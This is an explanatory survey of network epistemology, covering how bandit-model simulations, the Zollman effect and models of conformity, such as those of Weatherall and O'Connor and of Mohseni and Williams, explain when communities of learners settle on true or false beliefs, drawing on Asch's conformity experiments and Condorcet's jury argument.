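# Conformity, distrust and propaganda in epistemic networks: how groups of learners fail to reach the truth

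## How models of a learning community work

An epistemic network is a set of agents joined by links along which evidence or opinions pass. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists simulate these networks to study how communities come to hold true or false beliefs, in a field called network epistemology. The agents are learners who follow fixed rules for acting, sharing what they find and revising their beliefs. A modeller runs a simulation of perhaps ten agents until their opinions settle, repeats it thousands of times and counts how often the community reaches the truth. The modeller then changes one thing, such as who hears from whom, and repeats the process to see whether the count changes. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, the philosopher Kevin Zollman explains that simulation is used for a practical reason, since an experimenter can rearrange who talks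 to whom among five or ten volunteers but could hardly do so with ten thousand.

Much of this work tries to explain how honest people with good evidence within reach can still settle on a falsehood. Several researchers, for example, had seen bacteria in the stomach before 1900, and doctors later reported treating stomach ulcers successfully with antibiotics. But in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that the earlier sightings came from contamination. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis and worked on stomach acid for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Nobody seems to have cheated. It was sensible to trust a large, careful study over scattered small reports,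 but because nearly everyone did so, hardly anyone was still doing the research that could have exposed the mistake.

### The model, step by step

Most of this literature uses a model from economics. Bala and Goyal developed it in *Learning from Neighbors* (1993, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1998) to study how people learn about an option of unknown value, such as a new crop, when they can watch their neighbours try it. Zollman applied the model to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and modellers are still extending his version. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Impact the Public Uptake* (2025) uses it to study how links among scientists affect what citizens come to accept.

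The agents face a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates, where trying an option gives information only about that option. The simplest version has two options, A and B. Every agent knows that A succeeds half the time. B is slightly better and succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The agents know only that B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. For example, A could be the established treatment for a disease and B a new one.

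Each agent begins with a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that B is better than A. Zollman draws these at random, with every value equally likely, so a community starts with a range of opinions. In each round, an agent performs B n times if her credence is above 0.5, and A n times if it is below 0.5. (In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) credit Zollman with adding n to Bala and Goyal's model.) Each agent counts her successes and reports the number truthfully to her neighbours, the agents she is linked to. Everyone then revises their credence using their own results and their neighbours', and the next round begins.

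The revision follows Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds. A credence of 0.60 amounts to odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. A success with B is more probable if B is the better action, by a factor of (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and a failure is less probable by the same factor. Successes and failures therefore cancel one for one, and only the difference between them matters:

posterior odds = prior odds × ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)

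If ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If an agent with credence 0.60 tests B and sees 7 successes and 3 failures, the difference is 4, so her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 7.6 and her credence rises to about 0.88. With 5 successes, her credence doesn't change. With 4 successes and 6 failures, the difference is −2, so her odds drop to 1.5/2.25 ≈ 0.67 and her credence falls to 0.40. She now thinks A is better and stops testing B.

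That last outcome is a spurious result, an honest test result that happens to favour the worse action. Although B succeeds 60% of the time, about 17% of ten-trial tests produce four or fewer successes. An agent who has switched to A collects results only about A, whose success rate she already knows, so she can change her mind only if a neighbour is still testing B. By contrast, if B is in fact the worse action, agents who favour it keep testing it and discover their mistake. Zollman notes that in this case the community is certain to end up right.

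The model makes two important simplifications about its agents. They are short-sighted, always taking the action that looks best now and never trying B merely to learn about it. They also draw no inference from what their neighbours choose to do, only from how it turned out. A perfectly rational agent who noticed that a colleague had abandoned B might wonder what the colleague had seen. Bala and Goyal therefore call their agents "bounded Bayesian". They defend the restriction mainly because it keeps the model tractable, since a fully rational agent would have to reason about everyone else's reasoning and about who might experiment so that she doesn't have to.

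### How a whole group abandons the better action

Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, here called Ann, Ben, Carla and Dana. Their credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so Carla and Dana test it while the other two stay with the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments come out mildly against it. Each result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, as a single failed trial with ε = 0.1 would. The middle column below gives the credences after everybody has heard about both experiments. The last column gives the credences if the four sit in a ring, with Carla and Dana on opposite sides, so that neither hears the other's result.

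| Researcher | Before | All hear both results | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Carla | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Dana | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the middle column nobody is above 0.5, so no one will test the new treatment again and the community will never get more evidence about it. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In the ring Dana is still above 0.5 and runs another experiment. She may fail again and give up, but if she runs single trials at ε = 0.1, she has a little over a 40% chance of getting three more successes than failures before that happens. This would raise Ben, who hears from her, to about 0.59. Ben would then start testing, and his results would reach Carla.

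A modeller can stop a simulation once the agents reach a consensus. The consensus is incorrect if every agent has a credence below 0.5, since they then all perform A and learn nothing more. It is correct if every agent has become so sure of B that a reversal is no longer realistic. Zollman sets the threshold for a correct consensus at 0.9999, while Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) set it at 0.99 in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

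Bala and Goyal proved that in the basic model, all agents in a connected society, where a chain of links joins any two people, receive the same payoff in the long run. Intuitively, someone who keeps seeing a neighbour do better will eventually switch. Since A and B have different payoffs, everyone ends up taking the same action. Polarisation, where subgroups stably hold opposed beliefs or take opposed actions, therefore requires adding something to the model.

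They also observed that a finite community can always fail, because some finite run of bad luck would make even its most optimistic member give up B, and any such run has a probability above zero. An infinite community can fail too. In their most striking example, an infinite society is arranged along a line. Each person sees the neighbour on either side, and everyone also sees the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of B and tries it once. If all five royals fail, each person sees five failures against at most three local successes, and everyone gives up B at once, despite the infinitely many successes along the line. With ε = 0.1 and starting credences between 0.5 and 0.69, the chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4⁵, about 1%. Without the links to the Royal Family, the society is certain to learn that B is better.

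### The shapes of networks

Modellers compare a handful of standard network shapes. In a cycle, or ring, the agents form a circle and each one hears only from the two beside her. A wheel is a cycle with a hub, an agent linked to everyone else. A star has a hub but no links between the other agents, so all information passes through the hub. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. A network's density is the share of possible links that exist. With ten agents, a star has 9 links, a cycle has 10 and a complete network has 45.

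Other shapes imitate features of real social life. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) use a "clumpy" network, in which two cliques are joined by a single link, like two research schools connected by one friendship. Within each clique, every agent is linked to every other. In a small-world network, most links are local, so an agent's friends tend to know one another, but a few long-distance links provide shortcuts. In a random network, pairs of agents are linked by chance. In most of these models, links run in both directions and stay fixed throughout the simulation.

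### The Zollman effect

Fewer links can make a community of honest learners more accurate, because it settles on an option more slowly. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, named this the Zollman effect and measured it as the gap in success rates between the cycle and the complete network. The effect arises because sharing results improves each agent's judgement but also makes agents err at the same time. Suppose two agents have credence 0.60, again with ε = 0.1 and n = 10. If they work separately, each has a 17% chance of giving up B after the first round, and the chance that both do so is about 3%. If they share results, each judges on twenty trials, and the chance of giving up falls to 13%. But because they now have the same evidence, they give up together, so there is also a 13% chance that nobody is still testing B. In a sparse network,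 a run of bad results discourages only the agents who hear of it. The others continue testing B, and their later results can bring the discouraged agents back to it.

Zollman found the effect by simulating cycles, wheels and complete networks of up to about ten agents, with 10,000 runs for each. The cycle was the most reliable at every size, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The agents' problem was hard. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, B succeeded with probability 0.501 and each test had 1,000 trials, so about 46% of honest tests made the worse action look better. The effect shrinks as the problem gets easier, so the ranking is not general advice.

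Three shapes are weak evidence for a claim about density, and Zollman went on to simulate every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, where success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, density predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure. How unequally the links were distributed did not correlate with success, so having a hub did not in itself matter. Four of the five most reliable networks were so sparse that removing any one link would have split the community in two.

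The same simulations support the explanation. Zollman compared a complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results with B, about four times as many agents changed their action in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no tester in the next round. Sparse networks take longer to reach the truth, however, because they slow the spread of good results as well as bad ones. The fastest networks were complete or nearly so, and the average time to a correct consensus ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. Whether a few percentage points of accuracy are worth that delay depends on what is at stake, and Zollman does not settle the question.

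### When both actions are uncertain

In the model so far, a single number represents an agent's beliefs, and she knows in advance that B's success rate is one of two values. Real researchers seldom know this much. Zollman published a second version in 2010 that drops this assumption, and Weatherall and O'Connor use it in their work on conformity. Each agent now has a separate belief about each action's success rate, represented by a beta distribution. This is a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where the agent thinks the true rate is more likely to be.

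Two numbers, α and β, fix the shape of the curve, and one can read them loosely as counts of past successes and failures. The agent's estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After a test of n trials with s successes, she adds s to α and n − s to β. An agent who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 for action B estimates its success rate at 0.5. If she then sees 7 successes in 10 trials, her numbers become 8 and 4, and her estimate rises to 0.67. If she had started at 100 and 100, the same test would have raised her estimate only to 0.51. The two numbers therefore represent both her estimate and how firmly she holds it. Weatherall and O'Connor start their agents with values between 0 and 4, as if they had seen very little evidence.

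Agents can still lock in to the worse action, but in a slightly different way. Suppose someone estimates A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. She performs A, and her estimate of it falls towards its true value of 0.5. Her estimate of B stays at 0.25 because she never tries it. If that estimate had been 0.6, she would have switched to B once her estimate of A fell below it. In this version, a community gets stuck when its members underestimate an action that none of them is trying. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the Zollman effect appears here too. The one-number version is still used where it is more convenient. O'Connor and Weatherall prefer it for studying distrust, because the distance between two agents' beliefs is then the difference between two credences.

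### Sharing evidence and sharing opinions

The agents in all of these models share data, but in a large related literature they share only their opinions. In the most common type, which Zollman's survey calls the linear pooling model, each agent in each round states her opinion as a number and then adopts the average of her neighbours' numbers. In another type, each agent holds one of two opinions and adopts whichever most of her neighbours hold. In both types, no new evidence enters after the start. These models describe how a group combines what its members already believe, while bandit models also describe whether the members keep gathering evidence.

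An opinion conveys less information than the evidence behind it. If a colleague says that her credence in B is 0.40, she may have started out optimistic and seen a bad test, or she may have started at 0.40 and seen no evidence. If she reports "4 successes in 10", her listeners can weigh the result correctly, but if she reports only her credence, they cannot tell whether it reflects any evidence or whether they have already counted that evidence. Agents who average opinions therefore count the same information repeatedly and give too much weight to whoever has the most links. Weatherall and O'Connor describe publicly stating opinions as a relatively poor way to spread information, and think that data-sharing fits scientific communities better.

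The two kinds of model also differ in what counts as failure. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that most opinion models of polarisation do not treat any of the competing beliefs as true, so no group in them can be wrong, even when groups disagree. Exceptions include models in which some force pulls opinions towards a correct value. In a bandit model, the truth is fixed from the start, and agents get noisy evidence of it from how often B succeeds. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) treats this evidence as a very limited kind of argument, which seems fair because agents exchange results but never reasons for doubting a method or interpreting a result differently.

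An agent's opinion can also involve more than one theory. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), each agent holds two rival theories of combustion at once, the old phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. Agents can tell one another what each theory leads them to expect, or how strongly they favour one theory over the other. In one experiment, eight agents observed only how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight observed only how its mass changed. The simulated solid gained mass, as the oxygen theory predicts. When the agents exchanged only their expectations under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen, although the two groups were in contact throughout. When they also told each other which theory they favoured, both groups came to favour oxygen.

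## The view that pressure to conform derails learning

The agents described so far care only about finding the action that works. Real people also want to fit in, and Weatherall and O'Connor argue that this wish generally makes a community worse at reaching the truth. It can also make people unwilling to take the action they know is better.

Their argument starts from two episodes in the history of medicine. In 1846 the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis joined the first obstetrical clinic of the Vienna General Hospital, where student doctors treated poor women. About 10% of the patients died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door, where trainee midwives did the same work. Even women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital were less likely to die. In March 1847 a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. Semmelweis concluded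 that the students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from corpses to patients. He made them wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply. Other physicians took offence at the suggestion that their hands were unclean, could not reconcile the particles with their own theories of disease, and did not adopt the practice. Behavioral Scientist's *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, an extract from a book by O'Connor and Weatherall, adds that Semmelweis later brought deaths from the fever below 1% at a hospital in Budapest. His methods still did not catch on in his lifetime.

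The other episode happened earlier and ended better. In the early 1700s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, encountered variolation in Turkey. Variolation involves putting pus from a smallpox infection into a small scratch, which usually causes a mild illness followed by immunity. She had her young son variolated, but physicians in England were suspicious of a treatment that a woman had learned from other women in a non-Christian country. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the boy's procedure and knew it worked, yet he hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues. In 1722 Lady Mary persuaded Princess Caroline, wife of the future George II, to have two daughters variolated. The practice then spread quickly among the nobility.

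Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity held both practices back, but later helped variolation spread in England, where people conformed by copying a princess. They admit that nobody can know this from the historical record. Semmelweis's colleagues may have found his theory so improbable that no death rates could have persuaded them, or they may have thought him a quack and discounted his data. The two episodes are therefore better as illustrations of conformity than as evidence for its effects, and the case for those effects rests on the model.

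### When an agent gives in

Weatherall and O'Connor use the version of the bandit model in which both actions are uncertain, and they change only how agents choose. Each agent looks at what her neighbours did in the last round. If a of them performed A and b of them performed B, she expects the following payoffs:

payoff from A = expected success of A + k × (a − b)

payoff from B = expected success of B + k × (b − a)

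She performs whichever action has the higher payoff. The strength of conformity is k, and setting it to zero restores the basic model. She still learns in the same way, and everyone still reports results honestly. She assumes that her neighbours will repeat their last action, and she does not consider why they chose it. Someone in an information cascade, by contrast, follows others because they may know something.

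Suppose an agent privately rates B higher than A, by a gap g in expected success. She performs A anyway if its total payoff is greater, and collecting the terms in k turns that condition into 2k(a − b) > g. If more of her neighbours perform A than B, she gives in when

k > g / (2(a − b))

The factor of 2 is there because she both loses the reward for agreeing and incurs the penalty for disagreeing when she leaves the majority. If the gap is 0.05 and she has nine neighbours who all perform A, the threshold is 0.05/18, so a k of about 0.003 is enough.

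The same formula gives the largest gap in B's favour that an agent will ignore. The table uses the two strengths of conformity that Weatherall and O'Connor compare most closely.

| Neighbours performing A and B | k = 0.0005 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 0.009 | any gap |
| 5 and 4 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | none | none |

In most of their simulations, B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, so a well-informed agent sees a difference of 0.05. At the lower k, she chooses B even if nine neighbours disagree, but at the higher k, a majority of one against B is enough to stop her.

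### What happens to accuracy

The main simulations used ten agents who ran five trials per round for 10,000 rounds. The networks were random, with a 50% chance of each possible link, and Weatherall and O'Connor kept only the connected ones. They ran 10,016 simulations for each value of k. With no conformity, every community reached a consensus, and 96% of them reached the correct one. At k = 0.0005, the whole community still ended up performing B in 96% of runs. At k = 0.1, everyone performed B in 55% of runs and A in 44%, and the community split in the remaining 1%.

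A success rate of 55% is close to chance, and Weatherall and O'Connor think the outcome is roughly random. Agents who cared only about matching one another would be playing a pure coordination game. They would settle on whichever action happened to become more common early on, so neither action would have an advantage. As k rises, the community moves from learning towards this kind of coordination.

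They checked this explanation by adding options. One option succeeded 55% of the time and all the others 50%. At k = 0.5, communities settled on the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%, close to the 33%, 25% and 20% expected from picking at random. Without conformity, communities found the best of five options more than 88% of the time. So strongly conformist agents who choose correctly between two actions are mostly lucky. Researchers often have more than two hypotheses to choose from.

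Conformity does less damage when B is much better than A. Fewer tests then favour the worse action by chance, and agents have more to lose by conforming. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this helps to explain why variolation spread and hand-washing did not. The obstetricians were in no danger from childbed fever, and their patients were poor women outside their social circle, but Princess Caroline's daughters were living through a smallpox outbreak in London. In the extreme case, a belief has no practical consequences at all. Medieval naturalists wrote about the Vegetable Lamb of Tartary, a tree whose fruit supposedly contained tiny lambs, and agreeing with one another about it never harmed them.

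### Knowing better and doing otherwise

At k = 0.1, all ten agents acted alike in 99% of runs, but in only about 16% did they also all believe that they had chosen the better action. An agent can act against her beliefs because her beliefs depend only on evidence, while her actions also depend on what the agents around her do. A historical example is the physician Maitland, who believed in variolation but avoided performing it.

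An agent who believes in B but performs A produces no results about B, so her neighbours lose evidence that might have changed their minds. If everyone does this, the community is stuck with A. Conformity can also make people who wrongly favour A perform B, but this helps less than the lost evidence harms, because most communities would have reached B without conformity.

Conformity also makes lasting polarisation possible, which the basic model rules out. For example, ten agents might form two cliques of five joined by a single link, with one clique performing A and the other B. The agent at the A end of the link sees her outside neighbour's results and gradually learns that B is better by 0.05. But she has four neighbours performing A and one performing B, so a − b is 3, and she stays with A if k is above about 0.008. She reports only her own results, which concern only A, so the other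 members of her clique never see any evidence about B.

In networks of this shape, once k was large enough, 25% to 50% of runs ended in polarisation. Two cliques choosing independently at random would disagree half the time, which matches the top of that range. Polarisation was also common in small-world networks of 50 agents, and more so when agents had fewer links, because the sparser networks contained more cliques. The Zollman effect, which favours sparse networks, assumes that agents care only about what works. Among conformists, a sparse network made up of cliques can let a local error persist.

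More information does not always help. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a tight group in which every member also has a looser tie to outsiders who perform B. The members all learn that B is better but keep performing A because the rest of the group does. Ties to outsiders can still help by changing the balance of pressure. If the linking agent in the example above had three more outside neighbours performing B, the pressure on her would cancel out and she would follow the evidence. Where conformity is the problem, O'Connor and Weatherall therefore recommend connecting people to different groups. They warn that this would generally fail, or even backfire, where the groups distrust each other.

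A group's makeup also affects how much conformity hinders learning. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the philosopher Mike Schneider, who shows that new ideas spread less easily when scientists care about conforming and have their closest ties within their own country or ethnic group. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (2022), Fazelpour and Steel simulated mixed groups and found that demographic diversity can improve a group's performance by counteracting conformity, even if members of different backgrounds bring no special knowledge or skills. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* explains that people tend to conform to members of their own demographic group, so the presence of people from other groups lowers the pressure. This is compatible with Schneider's finding, which concerns groups that keep to themselves rather than work together.

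### Rings, hubs and occasional experiments

At k = 0.0005 the shape of the network made little difference, although complete networks did slightly worse than the others, as the Zollman effect would lead one to expect. At k = 0.1 shape mattered a great deal. Communities in a cycle ended up performing B in 87% of runs, and communities in a wheel in only 57%. (Weatherall and O'Connor replaced the charts for this comparison in 2023 to fix a small error, and left these two figures in the text.)

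The hub accounts for the difference. In a cycle, an agent on the border between a group performing A and a group performing B has one neighbour on each side. The pressures cancel and she gets evidence about both actions, so she eventually chooses B and the border moves. In a wheel, the same agent is also connected to the hub, which breaks the tie. At k = 0.1, the hub's choice outweighs any gap up to 0.2. The hub has the most influence, but its nine neighbours also put it under the most pressure, so it is less free than any other agent to follow the evidence. Many people looked to Princess Caroline too, but her rank shielded her from pressure in return, and the model has no agents like that.

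Conformity's one benefit in the cycle is that it can cut the number of rounds before everyone performs B by a quarter or more, with little effect on how often the community reaches that point. An agent may follow a neighbour in switching to B before seeing enough evidence to switch on her own. This is a small version of the benefit Zollman claims for conformity in models where agents share only opinions.

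Weatherall and O'Connor also tried giving each agent a small probability, in each round, of ignoring her neighbours and acting on her beliefs alone. Every time someone who privately favoured B did this, her neighbours received evidence about B. Sometimes several members of a clique happened to try B in the same round, and the others followed them in the next. The same coincidence can also pull a clique from B to A, but that is less likely because the agents' beliefs increasingly favour B. When agents rarely ignored their neighbours, communities still polarised and agents still acted against their beliefs. Both outcomes became less common as agents ignored their neighbours more often.

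Conformity was harmful in most networks and settings, even with experiments. The exception was the complete network, where strong conformity could improve the outcome by offsetting the Zollman effect. Combining conformity with experiments led some agents to hold a minority belief for longer and keep testing it occasionally, so good results had time to appear.

### When agents state opinions and listeners allow for pressure

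Weatherall and O'Connor's agents report their results honestly even when they choose their actions to fit in. In many public debates, people share only opinions rather than results, and may choose those opinions to fit in. *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2019) models this situation with listeners who know that speakers are under pressure to conform and take that into account.

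In each turn of their model, one randomly chosen agent receives a private piece of evidence about which of two claims is true, here that A or that B is better. She then publicly declares for one of them. Everyone in the network hears her, but she feels pressure only from her neighbours. Her payoff is a weighted average:

payoff from declaring for B = t × q + (1 − t) × r

Here q is her credence in B, r is the share of her neighbours who currently declare for B, and t is the weight she gives to the truth. The weight varies from person to person between 0 and 1, and nobody else knows hers. She declares for B if

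t(2q − 1) + (1 − t)(2r − 1) > 0

If her neighbours are evenly divided, r is 0.5 and the second term is zero, so she says what she believes. If they all declare for A, the condition becomes 2tq > 1. Someone with t = 0.6 then declares B only if her credence in B is above 0.83, and someone with t of 0.5 or less never does, however sure she is.

Listeners can see what a speaker's neighbours have declared and interpret her words accordingly. Suppose they start undecided, the evidence is of the kind Mohseni and Williams simulate, and weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an agent declares for B after all her neighbours have, listeners using Bayes' rule raise their credence in B from 0.50 to only about 0.56, since she may just be going along. They raise it to 0.75 if her neighbours are divided, and to about 0.81 if her neighbours have all declared for A, because only someone with good evidence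 and a strong regard for the truth would then declare for B.

Dissent is the most persuasive kind of declaration, but it is rare. On the same assumptions, if B is better and a speaker's neighbours all favour A, she will contradict them only a quarter of the time. Otherwise she agrees with them and moves listeners slightly away from the truth. On average, a declaration from a speaker whose neighbours are divided moves listeners about three and a half times as far towards the truth as hers does.

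Mohseni and Williams prove that such a community will, with probability one, eventually believe the truth and declare it unanimously, whatever the network's shape. Some agents care almost only about the truth, and private evidence is occasionally strong enough to overturn any opinion short of certainty. Every declaration therefore carries some information, and listeners who weigh it correctly eventually gather enough to learn the truth.

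The community may take a long time to reach the truth, and the shape of the network affects how long. Mohseni and Williams ran 10,000 simulations of 100 turns for each setting, with up to 20 agents. Cycles always did best and stars always did worst, with complete and random networks in between. Without conformity, shape would have made no difference, because every agent hears everything and the links transmit only pressure to conform. In a star, every agent except the hub has a single neighbour, so only the hub can have neighbours who disagree with each other. In a cycle, one dissenter can split the neighbourhoods of the two agents beside her, which frees them to say what they think. A complete network works best when the community is evenly split, since everyone's neighbours are then split too, but near a consensus it puts strong pressure on everyone.

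In both models, hubs do harm under conformity and rings do well, but the models differ on whether an error can last forever. Weatherall and O'Connor conclude that eventual convergence on the truth depends on how one builds the model, and a comparison of the two models' assumptions supports this.

The most important difference between the models is where evidence comes from. Mohseni and Williams's agents receive private evidence whatever anyone declares, but in a bandit problem there is evidence about B only if somebody performs B. A conformist who declares the wrong thing therefore conceals what she knows, while one who performs the wrong action prevents the community from finding out. Weatherall and O'Connor also give every agent the same k, and at k = 0.1 no agent would ever act against nine unanimous neighbours, whereas Mohseni and Williams guarantee that a few agents will say what they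 believe. Occasional experiments have a similar effect in the bandit model, which is why they weaken its lock-in. Mohseni and Williams's listeners, however, need to know how common conformists are and what pressure each speaker is under, which is a demanding assumption for real people.

Which set of assumptions fits better depends on the community. Physicians learn about a new treatment mainly when someone uses it, as in the bandit model. Citizens arguing about a policy already in force will see some of its effects whatever they say about it, which is closer to Mohseni and Williams's case.

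### Do people conform like this?

Both models assume that people will go against their own judgement to match others, and psychologists have tested this since the 1950s. Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on most trials. People judging alone made almost no mistakes. Asch's 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials in which the rest of the group did, according to Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023).

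Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this type, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people followed the group in 29% of the trials where it was wrong, but individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The closest replications of Asch's procedure averaged 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures emphasize the group over the individual, so it is unrealistic to use a single k for all communities.

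Recent experiments have found rates close to Asch's. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each with five confederates. Those who received no reward for accuracy gave the wrong answer 33% of the time when the group did. A 2019 experiment with 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Franzen and Mader cite, found 35%. The Bern participants also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics after hearing the confederates answer. The group's answer shifted theirs by 38 percentage points on average. For example, 72% said trade unions should have more power when the group said yes, and 29% when it said no. Franzen and Mader point out that the participants were students among strangers, answering fairly mild questions they may seldom have thought about.

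Several critics think textbooks give an incomplete account of Asch's findings. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that although about three-quarters of the participants conformed at least once, about 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, participants dissented 95% of the time when more than 80% but not all of the group gave the wrong answer.

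Weatherall and O'Connor's payoff rule fits poorly with Asch's finding that a break in unanimity reduced conformity from about a third of answers to about a twentieth. Under the rule, if one of nine neighbours dissents, a − b falls from 9 to 7, so the pressure drops by less than a quarter. If colleagues behave like Asch's participants, one visible dissenter could free far more people from conforming than the simulations allow. Asch also found that conformity rose steeply when the majority grew from two people to three, and hardly at all after that, while the rule adds the same pressure for each extra person. This second mismatch probably matters less, because Weatherall and O'Connor got essentially the same results, after rescaling k, when they used the share of neighbours instead of the number.

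One can also use Asch's results to judge which values of k are plausible. His participants could see the right answer, so the gap between the two answers was close to 1. To give in to seven unanimous people, an agent in the model would need a k above 1/14, or about 0.07. So the "high" setting of 0.1 is not outlandish for the people who conformed, though they had nothing at stake. But if everyone had the same k, either everyone or nobody would have conformed, so Mohseni and Williams's varying weights fit Asch's mixed results better.

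The experiments on stakes are the hardest to reconcile with the view, because rewards for accuracy sometimes increased conformity. If conformity is a preference that competes with success, making success more valuable should always reduce it. *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) tested this with a modified version of Asch's task. By Franzen and Mader's account, 90 participants tried to identify people they had seen, after hearing two confederates give wrong answers. Some could win $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize roughly halved the error rate on easy tasks, to 15%, but made people conform more on hard ones. In Bern, where the lines were fairly easy to judge, one Swiss franc per correct answer lowered the error rate from 33% to 25%. But in an online experiment with 391 people answering trivia questions, which Franzen and Mader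 also review, payment for correct answers made people side with the majority more often.

Weatherall and O'Connor mention the reversal on hard tasks in a footnote and suggest that uncertain people were relying on their peers to find the right answer. This explanation seems likely, but it limits how far the laboratory evidence supports their model. Researchers choosing between two treatments that differ by a few percentage points face a hard task with a lot at stake, so some of what looks like a wish to fit in may be an attempt to learn from others.

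## The view that copying others is reasonable and often helps

Someone who finds that all her colleagues disagree with her has learned something, because they may know things she doesn't. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, whom Weatherall and O'Connor quote, argue that people probably evolved a tendency to imitate because it lets them benefit from information that others worked hard to get. On this view, following the majority is often a sound way to reach the truth, particularly for people who can see what others think or do but not the evidence behind it.

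### Majorities pool evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose eleven judges must answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens about 75% of the time. With three judges, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

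Both assumptions about the judges matter. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. And if ten of the judges repeat what the first one says, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as the first judge alone, and adding more judges who copy doesn't improve that.

Condorcet's argument assumes that somebody counts the votes. Zollman's *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010) investigates whether conformity can pool opinions among people who hear only from their neighbours. Each agent gets one private signal about which of two theories is true, states the opinion the signal supports, and then repeatedly copies the majority of her neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor report that this copying often makes agents more likely to reach the correct belief, though the benefit depends on how reliable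 the signals are and how the network is structured.

In a simple model, eleven agents each start with a signal that is right 60% of the time, then copy the majority of their neighbours, keeping their own opinion if the neighbours are evenly divided. In a complete network, one round of copying brings everyone to the majority opinion, which raises each agent's chance of being right from 60% to 75%. In a ring, where each agent hears from only two others, one round raises it to about 65%. Opinions in the ring then tend to stop changing. Two adjacent agents who agree will never change their minds, because each always has a neighbour who agrees with her, so groups of agents can stay wrong indefinitely. Zollman notes in his survey that this kind of model often settles into lasting disagreement, especially when agents have few links.

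Most of the information can go unused in a star network, where each outer agent's only neighbour is the hub. If the outer agents revise their opinions first, all ten copy the hub, and the community is right only as often as the hub's own signal, 60% of the time. If the hub revises first, she adopts the majority opinion of the other ten, they copy her, and the community is right 75% of the time.

Whether copying helps also depends on whether the aim is to make individuals more accurate or the majority more accurate. In the complete network, a majority vote taken before any copying would be right 75% of the time. Copying there improves each individual's opinion but leaves the majority's accuracy unchanged, and in the unlucky star it lowers the majority's accuracy from 75% to 60%. According to Zollman, the majority does best in networks where everyone has the same number of links, provided that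 everyone is equally reliable. If some people are better informed than others, the better informed should have more links.

### When influential people conform

Real networks seldom give the most links to the best-informed people, and conformity can partly make up for this. Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, study agents who estimate a number and learn by averaging one another's stated opinions. Their agents may shade what they say in order to fit in:

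stated opinion = (1 − k) × true opinion + k × average of what neighbours state

Here the strength of conformity, k, is 0 for an honest agent and close to 1 for one who says almost exactly what her neighbours say. (Buechel and colleagues also allow negative values, for people who exaggerate their differences.) In each round the agents state their opinions, adjust them to one another, and then revise what they truly believe by averaging it with what they heard. If nobody exaggerates, everyone gives her own opinion some weight, and influence can pass from each agent to every other, the community reaches a consensus. That consensus is a weighted average of the opinions that people started with, and the weight on each person's starting opinion is proportional to

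(1 − k) × centrality

An agent's centrality measures how much attention others give her, with attention from influential people counting for more. Conforming therefore reduces an agent's influence. If everybody conforms to the same degree, the factor (1 − k) cancels out and the final consensus is the same as among honest agents. In the bandit model, by contrast, a uniform wish to conform was enough to bring success rates close to chance.

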